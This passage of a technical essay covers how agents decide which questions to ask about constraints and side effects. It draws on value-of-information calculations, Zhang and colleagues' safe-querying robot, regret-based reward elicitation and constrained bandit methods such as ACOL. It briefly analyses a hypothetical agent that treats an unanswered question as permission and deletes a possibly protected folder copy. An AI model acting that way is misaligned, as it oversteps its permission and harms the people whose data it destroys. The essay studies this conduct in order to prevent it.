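| Waits, and asks only if the later task arrives | (7 − 2)*q* = 5*q* |
| Never asks, and deletes the copy if the later task arrives | −23*q* |

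Asking today is better than waiting when 7*q* − 0.6 is greater than 5*q*, or when *q* is above 0.3. Below that, the agent would too often take up the manager's time with a task that never comes. If nobody will be available to answer later, waiting gains nothing, so asking today is better when *q* is above about 0.09. With an even chance of reaching somebody later, the threshold is about 0.13. An agent that expects the manager to leave the company soon should therefore ask about much less likely tasks than one that can message her at any time.

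The last row of the table shows an agent that treats an unanswered question as permission. If the later task arrives, the agent does 23 worse on average than if it had left the copy alone. A designer who knows an agent behaves like this should have it ask today if *q* is above 0.02. If it assumed permission today as well, it would pick the folder over the cache and do 31 worse on average. Waiting to ask is a reasonable way to save people's time only if the agent leaves things alone while it waits.

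Answers can also go out of date, for example when a new dispute leads to a new hold. Suppose today's answer has a 50% chance of being out of date by next month, and the agent will know if it is. It would then have to ask again half the time, so asking today would be worthwhile only if *q* were above 0.6.

When an act is reversible, an agent can also put off asking by acting first and letting the user correct the result. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent compares the value of a question with the value of a likely correction. On ambiguous factual questions, it asked for clarification less often when the simulated user could correct its answer, and in one set of tests it needed fewer exchanges with about the same accuracy. A wrong answer to a factual question is easy to correct, unlike the deletion of a folder with no backup.

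### Questions that are useful only together

Suppose the company has run ten projects and three are under a hold. The agent doesn't know which three, or which project the folder belongs to. A colleague can tell it the folder's project and a lawyer can tell it which projects are on hold, but asking either one lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5. If the agent learns only one of these facts, the chance that the folder is under a hold is still three in ten, so either answer alone is worth nothing. Both answers together tell the agent whether the folder is under a hold, which is worth 1.4. An agent that values one question at a time will ask neither and miss a net gain of 0.4.

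Economists call such pieces of information complements. *When Are Signals Complements or Substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2007) gives the example of an enemy's coded messages and the key to the code, each useless without the other. Pieces of information are substitutes when having one makes the other less useful. If two advisers use the same sources and will give identical advice, hearing the second adds nothing once the first has spoken.

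The value of a question depends on what the agent has already learned, and learning more can raise that value as well as lower it. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, a planner has to arrange door-to-door rides. A 25-minute limit on each ride makes no difference to a planner who has only the records, but it matters once the planner knows the day's other changes. An earlier return time for one of the vehicles matters a great deal by itself, but hardly at all once the planner knows the other facts.

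The usual shortcut is to pick the best observation at each step. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) explains that this would achieve at least 63% of the best possible total value if each further observation always added less than the one before. The value of information doesn't always diminish this way, because an agent may need several observations before it has reason to change its action, so the guarantee doesn't hold. To be exact, the agent would have to consider every possible sequence of observations, as *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013) points out. Ten questions can be asked in more than 3.6 million orders, even before the agent accounts for the possible answers.

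So most practical methods look only one step ahead, including those of Chajewska, Dong, Nguyen-Hien and their colleagues. One partial remedy is to evaluate small groups of questions as if each group were a single question. *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) does this by allowing a step to contain a fixed number of measurements. On the shared drive, an agent that considered pairs would find the two useful questions. The stopping rule of Chajewska and colleagues also helps. The remaining value of perfect information would still be 1.4, so an agent looking one step ahead would know that it had stopped too early, but not which questions to ask next.

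### The tasks an agent expects

The calculation for the backup server depended on *q*, which the agent has to get from somewhere. De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, proves that adding a separate task, with its own choice of acts and a payoff that adds to the first, never makes information less valuable. The converse also holds. If every possible piece of information is at least as valuable in one situation as in another, the first situation is equivalent to the second with a separate task added.

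Adding an option within a single task can lower or raise the value of an answer. If the backup server also had a cache worth 8, the answer about the folder would be worth 1.4 there instead of 7. But if the agent could at first delete only a cache, and the manager then let it consider the folder too, the value of the answer would rise from 0 to 1.4.

De Lara's theorem gives some support to exhaustive learning, because each additional task the agent might meet can only add to the value of a general answer. Several unlikely tasks can together make a question worth asking. Suppose nobody will be available later and there are five possible tasks like the one on the backup server, each with a 5% chance of arriving. Each adds 0.35 to the value of asking today, which is less than the shortfall of 0.6, but together they add 1.75. An agent that considers the tasks one at a time would wrongly decide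 not to ask.

The more tasks an agent expects to face, the more questions are worth asking, from a few if it expects only today's task to nearly all if it expects every imaginable one. Somebody therefore has to list the possible tasks and their probabilities before the formulas can be used to choose between task-directed and exhaustive learning. The formulas give no weight to a task missing from that list, however much harm the agent might do in it.

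### Constraints the agent has not thought of

An agent that assigns zero probability to a legal hold expects to gain 10 from deleting the folder and 8 from deleting the cache, so it deletes the folder. It calculates that asking about a hold is worth zero because it is already certain of the answer. If the true chance of a hold is 0.3, the expected result of deleting the folder is −23. The agent can't discover this blind spot by applying the same formula more carefully.

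A very small probability can have the same effect. In the backup-server task, a question costing 2 is worth asking only if the agent puts the chance of a legal hold above 2%. At 1%, it values the answer at 1, so it deletes the copy without asking. Deleting it is sensible if the 1% is accurate, but an agent that has never heard of legal holds might assign a similar probability to something being wrong in general.

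The LessWrong post *Value of Information Four Examples*, by a graduate student in operations research, notes that decision analysis usually assumes a "small world", in which the model is complete and unbiased. Choosing a career doesn't fit this assumption well, because specifying the options is probably harder than picking one. Finding out what people want left alone on a shared drive can be difficult for the same reason.

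Language models can suggest possibilities that a programmer would not have listed, but the agent still calculates with a short list. In one experiment by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, the agent considered five guesses at a time about what the user meant. It could replace these guesses as the conversation went on, but it ignored any constraint outside the current five when estimating the value of its next question.

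Dong and colleagues restrict their agent to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, because it has to work out the value of each possible reply in advance. This leaves out open questions such as "Is there anything else here I should leave alone?", which might reveal a constraint the agent had never considered. Tang and colleagues' tests can't show how well such questions work, because the person in them answers only questions about specific objects.

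## Finding which side effects to ask about

The language models in the study by Tang and colleagues had to guess which missing facts would matter. On the larger tasks, three of them learned the irrelevant twins at least as often as the facts that would change the plan. A planning program can instead calculate which facts matter if somebody gives it a list of the things it might change. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, worked out this calculation for a robot that has to turn off a switch.

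### The robot and the switch

The robot starts in one corner of a building and has to reach the switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest way is across a clean carpet, which the robot would make dirty. It could also go through door d1, which is open, and then open door d2. Two boxes, b1 and b2, stand on this route. Moving either one is quicker than walking round them, but they may hold something fragile, and only the user knows what is in them. The building also has a third box, b3, and a closed outside door, d3.

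Zhang and colleagues call each changeable part of the world a feature, such as the state of the carpet or the position of a box. The robot sorts the features into three sets. It knows it may change the free ones, which include its own location and the switch, and must not change the locked ones, such as a vase the user has warned it about. The carpet, the boxes and the doors are unknown, because nobody has told the robot whether it may change them.

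The robot treats unknown features as locked by default, so it may change one only after the user has explicitly permitted it. This rule is part of the planning problem itself. Let *x(s,a)* be the expected number of times the robot takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits counting for less, and let *r(s,a)* be the reward for doing so. The robot looks for the plan that solves

$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{with } x(s,a)=0 \text{ wherever a locked or unknown feature has changed}$$

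A further condition keeps the numbers consistent with how the robot can move. The solution is the safely optimal policy, the best plan that never enters a state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. Even opening a door and closing it again breaks this rule, because the door is open for a moment.

The rule doesn't use probabilities, unlike the value-of-information calculations for the shared drive. A robot that is 95% sure nobody minds a dirty carpet still has to ask before crossing it. *Receiver-Conditioned Clarification for Multi-Agent Food Assistance* (2026) uses a similar idea of relevance. Its planner keeps a question if a plan needs the answer as supporting evidence, even when the answer wouldn't change the preferred decision.

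### Plans that could turn out to be best

The robot finds the relevant features by planning under different possible answers. It first plans as if every unknown feature were free. The best plan is to cross the carpet, so the carpet goes on its list. If the carpet is locked, the best plan is to move b1 and open d2, so those two join the list. If the carpet and b1 are locked, the robot would move b2 instead, which adds b2. If the carpet and both boxes are locked, it would walk round the boxes and open d2, which is already on the list. If the carpet and d2 are locked, no plan reaches the switch.

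| Plan | Unknown features it changes | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the carpet | carpet | 8 |
| Move b1 and open d2 | b1, d2 | 11 |
| Move b2 and open d2 | b2, d2 | 12 |
| Walk round the boxes and open d2 | d2 | 14 |

(The order of the plans comes from the paper, but the step counts are invented.)

Zhang and colleagues call these four plans dominating policies. A dominating policy is one that would be safely optimal if a particular set of the unknown features were locked and the rest were free. A feature is relevant if at least one dominating policy changes it. Box b3 and door d3 are irrelevant because no combination of answers would lead the robot to move that box or open that door. Door d1 is also irrelevant because it is already open.

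The four relevant features can be locked or free in 16 combinations, but the robot has to plan for only five. The other 11 follow from plans it has already made. For example, whenever the carpet is free, the best plan is to cross it, whatever the user thinks about the boxes. Planning separately for every combination of all seven unknown features would mean solving 128 problems.

The robot can safely stop when the list stops growing, because it has then found the best plan for every possible set of locked features. For any set *L*, the robot has already found the best plan with only the listed features in *L* locked. That plan changes no unlisted features, since any feature it changed would have been added to the list. It therefore respects every lock in *L*, and since it is the best plan under only some of those locks, it is also the best under all of them.

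The amount of work saved depends on how many of the building's features are relevant. In the worst case, each relevant feature doubles the number of planning problems, while irrelevant features add none. A warehouse with thousands of boxes may be manageable if only a few of them stand near a useful route.

### Choosing a few features to ask about

Even the relevant features may be too many to ask about. Zhang and colleagues consider a robot that already has a safe plan and may interrupt the user once to ask about at most *k* features. Suppose the building also has a 20-step detour that changes nothing. The robot could take it without asking, but a good question might save time.

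Let *u(Q,C)* be the value of the robot's best plan after it asks about the features in *Q*, when the user is in fact willing to have the features in *C* changed. The robot can use only the features that are in both sets, because it has no permission for the others. The maximum regret of a query is the most the robot could lose by asking it instead of some other query *Q′* of the same size:

$$\mathrm{MR}(Q)=\max_{Q'}\,\max_{C}\,\bigl[\,u(Q',C)-u(Q,C)\,\bigr]$$

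The minimax-regret query makes this worst case as small as possible. If the robot may ask about two features, three of its choices compare as follows.

| Features it asks about | Worst case for this query | Steps lost |
|---|---|---|
| carpet and d2 | only b1 and d2 are free | 14 − 11 = 3 |
| carpet and b1 | only b1 and d2 are free | 20 − 11 = 9 |
| b1 and d2 | only the carpet is free | 20 − 8 = 12 |

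The other pairs do no better than the second row, so the robot should ask about the carpet and d2. In the worst case for that query, it walks round the boxes when it could have moved b1.

Because the criterion ignores probabilities, the robot can ask about something the user is almost certain to refuse. It will ask about crossing even an antique carpet if the route across it is short enough. Zhang and colleagues also ran tests in which the user had a fixed probability of saying that a feature was free. They compared their method with a greedy one that builds a query by adding features that reduce the maximum regret. Their method did better except at very low probabilities, where asking hardly ever helped, and at very high ones, where the greedy method did equally well.

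Finding the exact minimax-regret query could require comparing every group of features the robot might ask about. The paper proves two shortcuts that never discard the best query. In one example, a robot that may ask about two features faces a row of carpets, and it needs to consider only the first three, however long the row is. In another layout, the shortcuts don't help and the robot has to compare every pair.

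The main experiment used a simulated room of 6 by 6 squares with ten randomly placed carpets, over 1,500 trials. Crossing bare floor usually carried a penalty and crossing a carpet never did, so the robot stood to gain from permission to cross carpets. The left column and top row never held carpets, so the robot always had a safe path. The method found a minimax-regret query every time. Comparing all possible queries gave the same results but became so slow that the researchers report its running time only for queries of up to three features.

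The greedy alternative often chose equally good queries when the robot could ask about only a few features, but it fell behind as that limit rose. When the robot could ask about nearly everything, all the methods found good queries. The largest advantage came when ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about at most four. These scores come from the regret formula, and no people answered the queries, so they measure only how well the robot chose what to ask.

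In one variation, the robot might be allowed to open a door only if it closed it afterwards. The greedy method used both its questions on door d2, asking whether it was locked and whether it had to be closed again. The answer to the second question matters little, because closing a door takes only one extra step. The minimax method asked about d2 and the carpet.

### When the robot has no safe plan

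If the original building had no long way round, the robot would have no safe plan until it got some permission. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) addresses this case. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it either has a safe plan or can prove that none exists. It starts with a probability that each feature is free, and tries to keep the expected number of questions low.

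In the paper's worked example, two routes lead to the switch. The paper identifies the features only by number, so suppose both routes pass through the same door, the upper one also crosses a carpet, and the lower one also requires moving a box. The door is free with probability 0.5, and the carpet and the box are each free with probability 0.6.

A natural shortcut is to pick the route most likely to be allowed and ask first about the part of it most likely to be free. That means starting with the carpet or the box. The best order starts with the door. If the door is locked, the robot can stop after one question, because both routes need it. If it is free, the robot asks about the carpet, and then about the box only if the carpet is locked. The expected number of questions is

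$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 3) = 1.7$$

Now suppose the robot follows the shortcut and starts with the carpet. If the carpet is free, it still has to ask about the door, which makes two questions. If the carpet is locked, it asks about the box. A locked box ends the search at two questions, but a free one means asking about the door as well. The expected number is

$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times (0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 3) = 2.24$$

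The shortcut does worse because it accounts only for yes answers. A no from the user can also end the need for questions, and a no about the door rules out both routes.

Zhang and colleagues turn this observation into two set-cover problems, where the goal is to choose as few items as possible so that every set in a collection contains at least one of them. To prove that no safe plan exists, the robot has to find a locked feature on every route, here {door, carpet} and {door, box}. To prove that a safe plan exists, it has to find a free feature in every minimal group of features that could block all the routes. These groups are {door} and {carpet, box}, because the door blocks both routes by itself and the carpet and box block them together.

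The simpler of their two methods scores each question by its expected progress on both problems. The door is in one of the two blocking groups and on both routes, so it scores 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. The carpet is in one blocking group and on one route, so it scores 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × ½ = 0.5. The box also scores 0.5. The robot therefore asks about the door first, which is the best choice.

This method can take more questions than necessary when one outcome is much more likely than the other. Suppose the door is free with probability 0.9, while the carpet and the box are each free with probability 0.1. A safe route then exists about 17% of the time, so the robot should look for proof that none exists. The simple method still starts with the door and needs 2.71 questions on average. The paper's second method estimates how likely each outcome is, starts with the carpet or the box, and needs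 2.09.

In simulated rooms with 10 to 14 carpets, the robot asked nearly as few questions with either method as with the best possible strategy. Calculating that strategy took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, and both methods were much faster. The second method also came closest to the ideal in a larger room with 40 carpets, even though the robot had only five seconds to list the routes and blocking groups and might not finish.

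A robot that proves there is no safe plan stops and tells the user. When a constraint blocks a plan, the planner in *Receiver-Conditioned Clarification for Multi-Agent Food Assistance* also looks for changes to the user's preferences that would make the plan possible, and asks the user to accept one.

### Leaving some rewards unknown

The same approach works when the robot has to learn how much a person values things, as well as what it may change. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) studied agents whose actions have known effects but unknown rewards. A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of states, actions and rewards. People find it slow and difficult to state rewards precisely, so the method aims to find an optimal or nearly optimal plan while asking for as little precision as possible. The agent can ask questions such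 as "is this worth at least *b*?"

After each answer, the agent finds the plan with the smallest maximum regret across all the sets of rewards that still fit the answers. When that regret reaches zero, the plan is optimal whichever set is correct. The agent can reach this point without knowing the rewards exactly. For example, if one plan is worth between 5 and 9 and no other plan can be worth more than 4, the agent should choose the first plan and doesn't need to ask for its exact value.

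The method illustrates task-directed learning because an agent with zero regret has a proof that more questions could not improve its plan, even if it has learned only part of what the person values. But the proof covers only one set of states, actions and possible moves between states. If a change in the surroundings forces the agent through states it never asked about, it has to recalculate the regret with whatever it knows.

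An agent that stops asking early because it accepts a small maximum regret may still do something whose value to the person is uncertain, as long as the possible loss is small. The robot with the switch would not do this without permission.

Computing minimax regret exactly can also be slow, because it is NP-hard in these problems and no known method is fast on every large case. Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, speed it up by listing the plans that are best under at least one possible set of rewards, much as Zhang and colleagues list dominating policies. As the person answers, the agent drops plans that can no longer be best. The full list is often too long to use, but part of it may be enough. In their tests, the error from using an incomplete list fell to well under 1% of its initial size after 500 plans.

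### The box and the door nobody asked about

Suppose the user has told the robot that it may open d2 but must keep the carpet clean. The robot has walked round the boxes and turned off the switch. It never asked about b3 or d3, so both are still in the unknown set. The robot leaves these known unknowns alone by default.

The next day the user asks the robot to take the rubbish out through d3. The user's constraints haven't changed, so the robot can keep its answers about d2 and the carpet, but it has to calculate relevance again. The best plan for the new task opens d3, so d3 is now relevant, and so is b3 if it stands in the way. The robot asks about both before touching them. If nobody is there to answer, the robot leaves the rubbish inside, which is inconvenient but does no damage.

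Careless programming could remove this protection. Calculating relevance takes a lot of computation, so a programmer might delete b3 and d3 from the robot's model once the first calculation has shown that they don't matter. The robot would then open d3 in its next plan as if doing so changed nothing, because its model would no longer include d3 as a feature it was unsure about. A feature is irrelevant only for a particular task in a particular building. Even with the same task, if somebody blocked the way across the carpet or round the boxes, the best plan might involve b3.

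Mistakes in choosing questions are less serious because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the robot's safety depends on the plan it carries out, and that plan changes only features known to be free. A rough calculation of relevance may lead the robot to ask a useless question or miss a faster route, but the robot still won't move a box without permission. Designers can therefore use approximations to choose questions in large buildings, as long as the planner still applies the default lock without approximation.

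### What the guarantee assumes

The lock excludes every state in which the robot's model predicts a forbidden change, so the model has to be correct. If b3 is leaning against b1, moving b1 may tip b3 over. If the model leaves this out, a robot with permission to move only b1 could also damage b3. Zhang and colleagues also assume that features stay as they are unless the robot changes them, which is unlikely in a building where people live or work.

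Someone also has to supply the list of features. The 2018 paper mentions a cat that could escape through an open door, but the robot's list includes doors and no cat. The cat is safe as long as the doors are locked by default, but it loses that protection when the user, thinking only of draughts, says the robot may open d3. The rug in the example from Saisubramanian and colleagues has even less protection, because nothing in that robot's model represents it. Agents that ask for help in unfamiliar states may catch some of these cases.

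The method treats each answer as independent, so the robot learns nothing about b2 from permission to move b1. If all the boxes hold the same kind of thing, asking about each one wastes the user's time. Treating answers as independent is more dangerous when one permission depends on another, as in the paper's example of interior doors that may stand open only while the outside doors are closed. A user asked separately about d2 and d3 might truthfully say yes to each, and a robot that then leaves both open breaks the rule. The researchers suggest asking about combinations or requiring the robot to close such doors again, though asking about combinations can greatly increase the number of plans to consider.

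Other methods do infer one answer from another. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) uses a person's feedback about some situations to train a program that predicts side effects in others. In four simulated settings, this method avoided side effects about as well as the alternatives, or better, with the same amount of feedback. But the robot starts from the opposite default, assuming that all its actions are harmless until feedback shows otherwise. If the robot runs out of questions before anyone objects to moving a box, for example, it will treat moving boxes as harmless.

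Both approaches assume that people answer correctly. But people often can't say in advance what they would accept, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* They gave language-model agents travel requests that ruled out trips the traveller would gladly have taken, such as one with lower-rated but much cheaper restaurants. The traveller was a simulation they had checked against the choices of 20 people. When an agent asked about preferences and revised the request, a planner then found an acceptable trip 22% of the time. This rose to 35% when the agent instead showed the traveller trips that broke the original request.

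Those travellers were too strict at first. A user who is too strict with the robot might refuse to let it cross the carpet without realising that the alternative is to move a box of wine glasses. Showing the user both plans could help. Agreeing too readily does more harm. If the user forgets about the glasses and says that the robot may move b1, the robot adds b1 to its free features and can move it in every later task. It won't ask about b1 again, because it asks only about features it still counts as unknown.

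## Spending measurements only where the choice depends on them

The robot in the previous section asked about each feature once and could trust the answer. But many constraints are matters of degree, and people's answers about them vary. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner et al., 2022) gives the example of a car manufacturer choosing between driving programs. The manufacturer can easily calculate how quickly each program reaches its destination, but it needs people to judge whether the ride feels safe and comfortable. One passenger may rate a ride 4 and another 6, so the manufacturer has to collect many ratings, each of which takes someone's time.

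Experimental design is the theory of choosing which measurements to take so that a limited number of them yields the most information. Here a measurement is one passenger's rating of a ride, and the manufacturer has to decide which rides to have passengers rate.

### Splitting a hundred ratings

Suppose discomfort depends on how closely a program follows other cars and how sharply it takes bends. Let *x* be the pair of numbers that measure these two features of a program, and let *φ* be the weights passengers give them. The manufacturer doesn't know *φ*. The program's discomfort is *φᵀx*, the weighted sum of the two numbers. A program is acceptable if its discomfort is no higher than some limit. Each rating equals the true discomfort plus random noise.

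The design matrix summarises which rides the manufacturer has tested:

$$A=\sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}$$

If the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the estimated discomfort of program *x* is

$$\sqrt{x^{\top}A^{-1}x}$$

The ratings themselves don't appear in this formula, so the manufacturer can compare ways of spending them before anyone gets into a car. Suppose it can afford 100 ratings, and each test ride shows either close following or sharp cornering. With *n* ratings for one of these, the standard error of its weight is 1/√*n*. (The figures are invented.)

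| Ratings for following and cornering | Standard error, following | Standard error, cornering |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 98 and 2 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

A G-optimal design, here the even split, makes the largest standard error among all the options as small as possible. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that with *d* independent features and *n* ratings, the largest standard error under such a design is √(*d*/*n*). A manufacturer that doubles the number of features therefore needs twice as many ratings for the same accuracy.

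The uneven split is better if the first job is motorway driving and the programs differ only in how closely they follow other cars, because the cornering ratings don't help the manufacturer decide. Suppose the manufacturer accepts a program only when the whole 95% confidence interval for its discomfort is below the limit. If a program's true discomfort is 0.25 below the limit, the manufacturer will accept it about 70% of the time with the 98/2 split and 42% of the time with the even one.

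These calculations assume that the errors are independent and average out. More ratings don't help if everyone makes the same mistake. For example, a manager who wrongly believes that a folder is free of legal holds will give the same wrong answer no matter how often the agent asks.

### Finding the best acceptable option

With only two features and one job, the manufacturer can see where to use its ratings. Lindner and colleagues study the general problem, which they call constrained linear best-arm identification. An "arm" is an option, named after the arms of slot machines. The learner knows how well each option achieves the goal but doesn't know the constraint. It has to find the best option that satisfies the constraint, using as few measurements as possible.

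They prove a lower bound on how many measurements this takes. If the limit is set at zero, so that *φᵀx* is the distance from it, a learner that may be wrong with probability at most *δ* needs on average at least

$$2\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\;\max_{x\in B}\frac{x^{\top}A_\lambda^{-1}x}{(\phi^{\top}x)^2}$$

Here *λ* is the share of measurements that goes to each option, and *A_λ* is the design matrix for those shares. The set *B* contains the right answer and every option that would score at least as well on the goal. The learner has to establish that the right answer is acceptable and that the faster programs are not. Slower programs don't appear in the bound, regardless of how uncomfortable they are.

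The number of measurements needed to tell whether an option meets a limit is inversely proportional to the square of its distance from that limit, so an option half as far away needs four times as many. A tiny error near the limit can also lead to the wrong choice. In an example from *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Linear Constraints* (2024), shifting a constraint by 0.005 changes which policy is best.

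A learner can't aim directly at the set *B*, because it would have to know the answer first. Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL), uses the options that are still in doubt instead. After each round of measurements, it calculates a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* for each option's constraint value. An option with *u* ≤ 0 is almost certainly acceptable, and one with *l* > 0 is almost certainly not. If *r̄* is the best reward among the options it knows to be acceptable, the options still in doubt are

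$$U_t=\{x:\ l_t(x)\le 0<u_t(x)\ \text{ and }\ \text{reward}(x)>\bar r\}$$

For the next round, ACOL chooses the shares *λ* that minimize the largest value of *xᵀA_λ⁻¹x* within *U_t*. This is the G-optimal rule applied only to the doubtful options. ACOL may still test an option outside the set if the result reduces uncertainty about an option inside it. When the set is empty, ACOL stops and recommends the acceptable option with the highest reward.

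Each round halves the target width of the confidence intervals. If the closest option is 0.05 from the limit, ACOL needs at most five rounds. Apart from small rounding terms, it takes no more than

$$8\log\!\left(\frac{K r^2}{\delta^2}\right)\sum_{t=1}^{r}\min_\lambda\max_{x\in U_t}\frac{x^{\top}A_\lambda^{-1}x}{(\phi^{\top}x)^2}$$

measurements, where *K* is the number of options and *r* the number of rounds. The ratio is the same as in the lower bound, but the maximum now covers the options in doubt.

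ACOL doesn't always save many measurements. If the options are all unrelated and equally close to the limit, any method needs on the order of *d*/*C*² measurements, where *C* is each option's distance from the limit. A G-optimal design also achieves this, up to logarithmic factors. ACOL has an advantage when it can quickly rule out many options, or when many of them don't affect the choice.

Maiti, Xu and Jamieson (2026), in *On the Power of Adaptivity for ε-Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, found a similar limit in the related problem where the rewards are unknown and there is no constraint. For several natural sets of options, a learner that adjusts its measurements as results come in beats the best fixed plan by at most a logarithmic factor in the worst case. They also constructed a set where the adaptive learner does far better. Its options fall into *k* separate regions of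 *d* dimensions each. A simple fixed plan measures every region thoroughly, which takes on the order of *kd*² measurements. The adaptive learner finds a promising region first, so it needs only about *kd* + *d*². With 100 regions of 10 dimensions, that is about 1,100 measurements instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. A fixed plan has the practical advantage that the manufacturer can send out all its passengers at once.

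### Irrelevant features and simulated driving

Lindner and colleagues built an artificial problem to test whether ACOL ignores irrelevant dimensions. The right answer lies just inside the limit, and a second option lies along the same dimension just outside it. Every other option has its own dimension, is clearly acceptable and contributes nothing to the goal. The researchers then added more of these irrelevant dimensions.

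Every method found the right answer. As the number of dimensions grew, the G-optimal design and a method that tested all options equally often needed more measurements, while the number for ACOL stayed flat. Much of this difference comes from how far the options were from the limit. In these tests, the two important options were 0.05 away and the others were 1 away, so finding which side of the limit one of the others is on takes about 1/400 as many measurements. ACOL can do this with a rough check, while a G-optimal design keeps measuring those options as precisely as the rest.

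The second test used a driving simulator with a three-lane road and one other car. The goal was to drive at a target speed, and the constraint combined rules such as staying on the street and not getting too close to other cars. The learner chose from a set of ready-made driving programs and received a yes-or-no verdict on each one it tried. A formula with some randomness supplied the verdicts in place of human passengers.

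ACOL needed fewer verdicts than the other methods with guarantees, but still about 100,000. A person giving one every ten seconds would need about seven working weeks. The researchers reduced the number to about 1,000, or less than three hours of work, by using narrower confidence intervals than the theory requires, but the algorithm then has no guarantee of being right. They found how narrow the intervals could safely be by comparing the recommendations with the correct answer, which a manufacturer wouldn't have. A width that works in one simulator may be too narrow somewhere else.

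ACOL also relies on testing unacceptable programs, which is harmless in a simulator. On a simple problem with ten options, the researchers compared a version of ACOL with a learner that tried only options it already knew to be acceptable. The cautious learner needed many more measurements on that problem and got stuck on the others. An agent that can ask about hypothetical rides therefore has a large advantage over one that can learn only from rides it already knows are acceptable.

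### Information about the choice

ACOL assumes that the agent knows the goal and has to learn the constraint. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) had earlier applied the same idea to an agent that has to learn what people value. Its example is a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot can take only four steps, which leaves two routes that could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither passes the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn the person's taste for each food equally well would ask about all four.

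Their method, IDRL, first draws many sets of rewards that fit the answers so far and finds a good policy for each. From these candidates it picks the two policies, *π*₁ and *π*₂, whose difference in total reward *G* is most uncertain. It then asks the question *q* whose answer *y* is expected to reveal most about that difference:

$$q^*=\arg\max_q\; I\bigl(G(\pi_1)-G(\pi_2);\,(q,y)\bigr)$$

*I* stands for information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty. As in Regan and Boutilier's method, the agent can choose between the policies without knowing the exact total reward of either.

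In one test, a simulated swimming robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, while a simulated expert rated clips of its movement. After 20 ratings, the regret was 2.4 with IDRL and between 11.8 and 13.3 with three other ways of choosing clips. IDRL's queries were mostly about the parts of the corridor that affected its next policy, though its overall model of the reward wasn't necessarily more accurate than those of the other methods.

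IDRL takes much more computation, about 40 hours on this task compared with two or three for the alternatives. Its advantage was also less consistent in a larger set of standard movement tasks, where the expert compared pairs of clips. It learned faster on average, but in a few tasks it did worse than choosing questions at random.

In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) draw a similar distinction for programs that learn to make predictions. A common rule for choosing examples to label, called BALD, selects those expected to give the most information about the model's parameters, the numbers the program adjusts as it learns. They propose a rule called EPIG, which uses a distribution of the cases that matter, supplied by the designer. EPIG selects the example whose label is expected to most reduce uncertainty about the program's predictions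 for those cases.

They prove that measurements can provide a lot of information overall but almost none about what the task requires. Suppose a program is learning a curve and needs its height only between 0 and 1. It measures the height at *M*, 2*M*, 3*M* and so on up to *M*². As *M* grows, the total information about the curve increases without limit, but the information about the part between 0 and 1 approaches zero.

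In an artificial classification task with 100,000 examples to choose from, BALD did worse than random choice because it kept picking unusual examples, while EPIG did well. EPIG also had a large advantage when the task was to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. On three other standard datasets, EPIG matched or beat BALD.

Bickford Smith and colleagues note that in linear models, learning more about the parameters usually improves predictions everywhere. The car example is linear, but the distinction between learning parameters and improving predictions still affects how to split the ratings. If each weight initially has a standard deviation of 1, the even split provides 5.7 bits of information about the two weights together, and the 98/2 split only 4.1. But the 98/2 split provides more information about following distance (3.3 bits against 2.8), which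 is all the manufacturer needs for the motorway.

### When the next job depends on cornering

Suppose the manufacturer now wants to use its cars on mountain roads. The programs for this job all keep the same distance from other cars, but they take bends differently. Passengers' constraints haven't changed, so the manufacturer reuses its 100 ratings.

The table shows what happens when a program's true discomfort is 0.3 from the limit. One manufacturer accepts any program whose best estimate is below the limit. The other accepts a program only if the whole 95% interval is below the limit.

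| Ratings for following and cornering | Standard error, cornering | Trusting manufacturer accepts a program 0.3 over the limit | Cautious manufacturer accepts a program 0.3 under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 and 2 | 0.71 | 34% | 6% |
| 79 and 21 | 0.22 | 8% | 28% |
| 50 and 50 | 0.14 | 2% | 56% |

With the 98/2 split, the trusting manufacturer accepts an unacceptable program about a third of the time. The cautious one does so less than 1% of the time, but it rejects nearly every acceptable program. To narrow its interval to 0.3 on either side, it needs 43 ratings for cornering, 41 more than it has. If it can still find passengers when the mountain job arrives, it can collect those ratings then, and it will have lost little by concentrating on the motorway first.

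The middle row uses the method from Bian and Tan's *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2025). Their learner mixes measurements aimed at the decision with a shrinking share of G-optimal ones. The G-optimal share is *t*^(−1/4) at measurement *t*, so it falls to a half by the 16th measurement and a tenth by the 10,000th. Out of 100 ratings, about 41 would be G-optimal. If the manufacturer used all the rest on following distance, cornering would get about 21 ratings.

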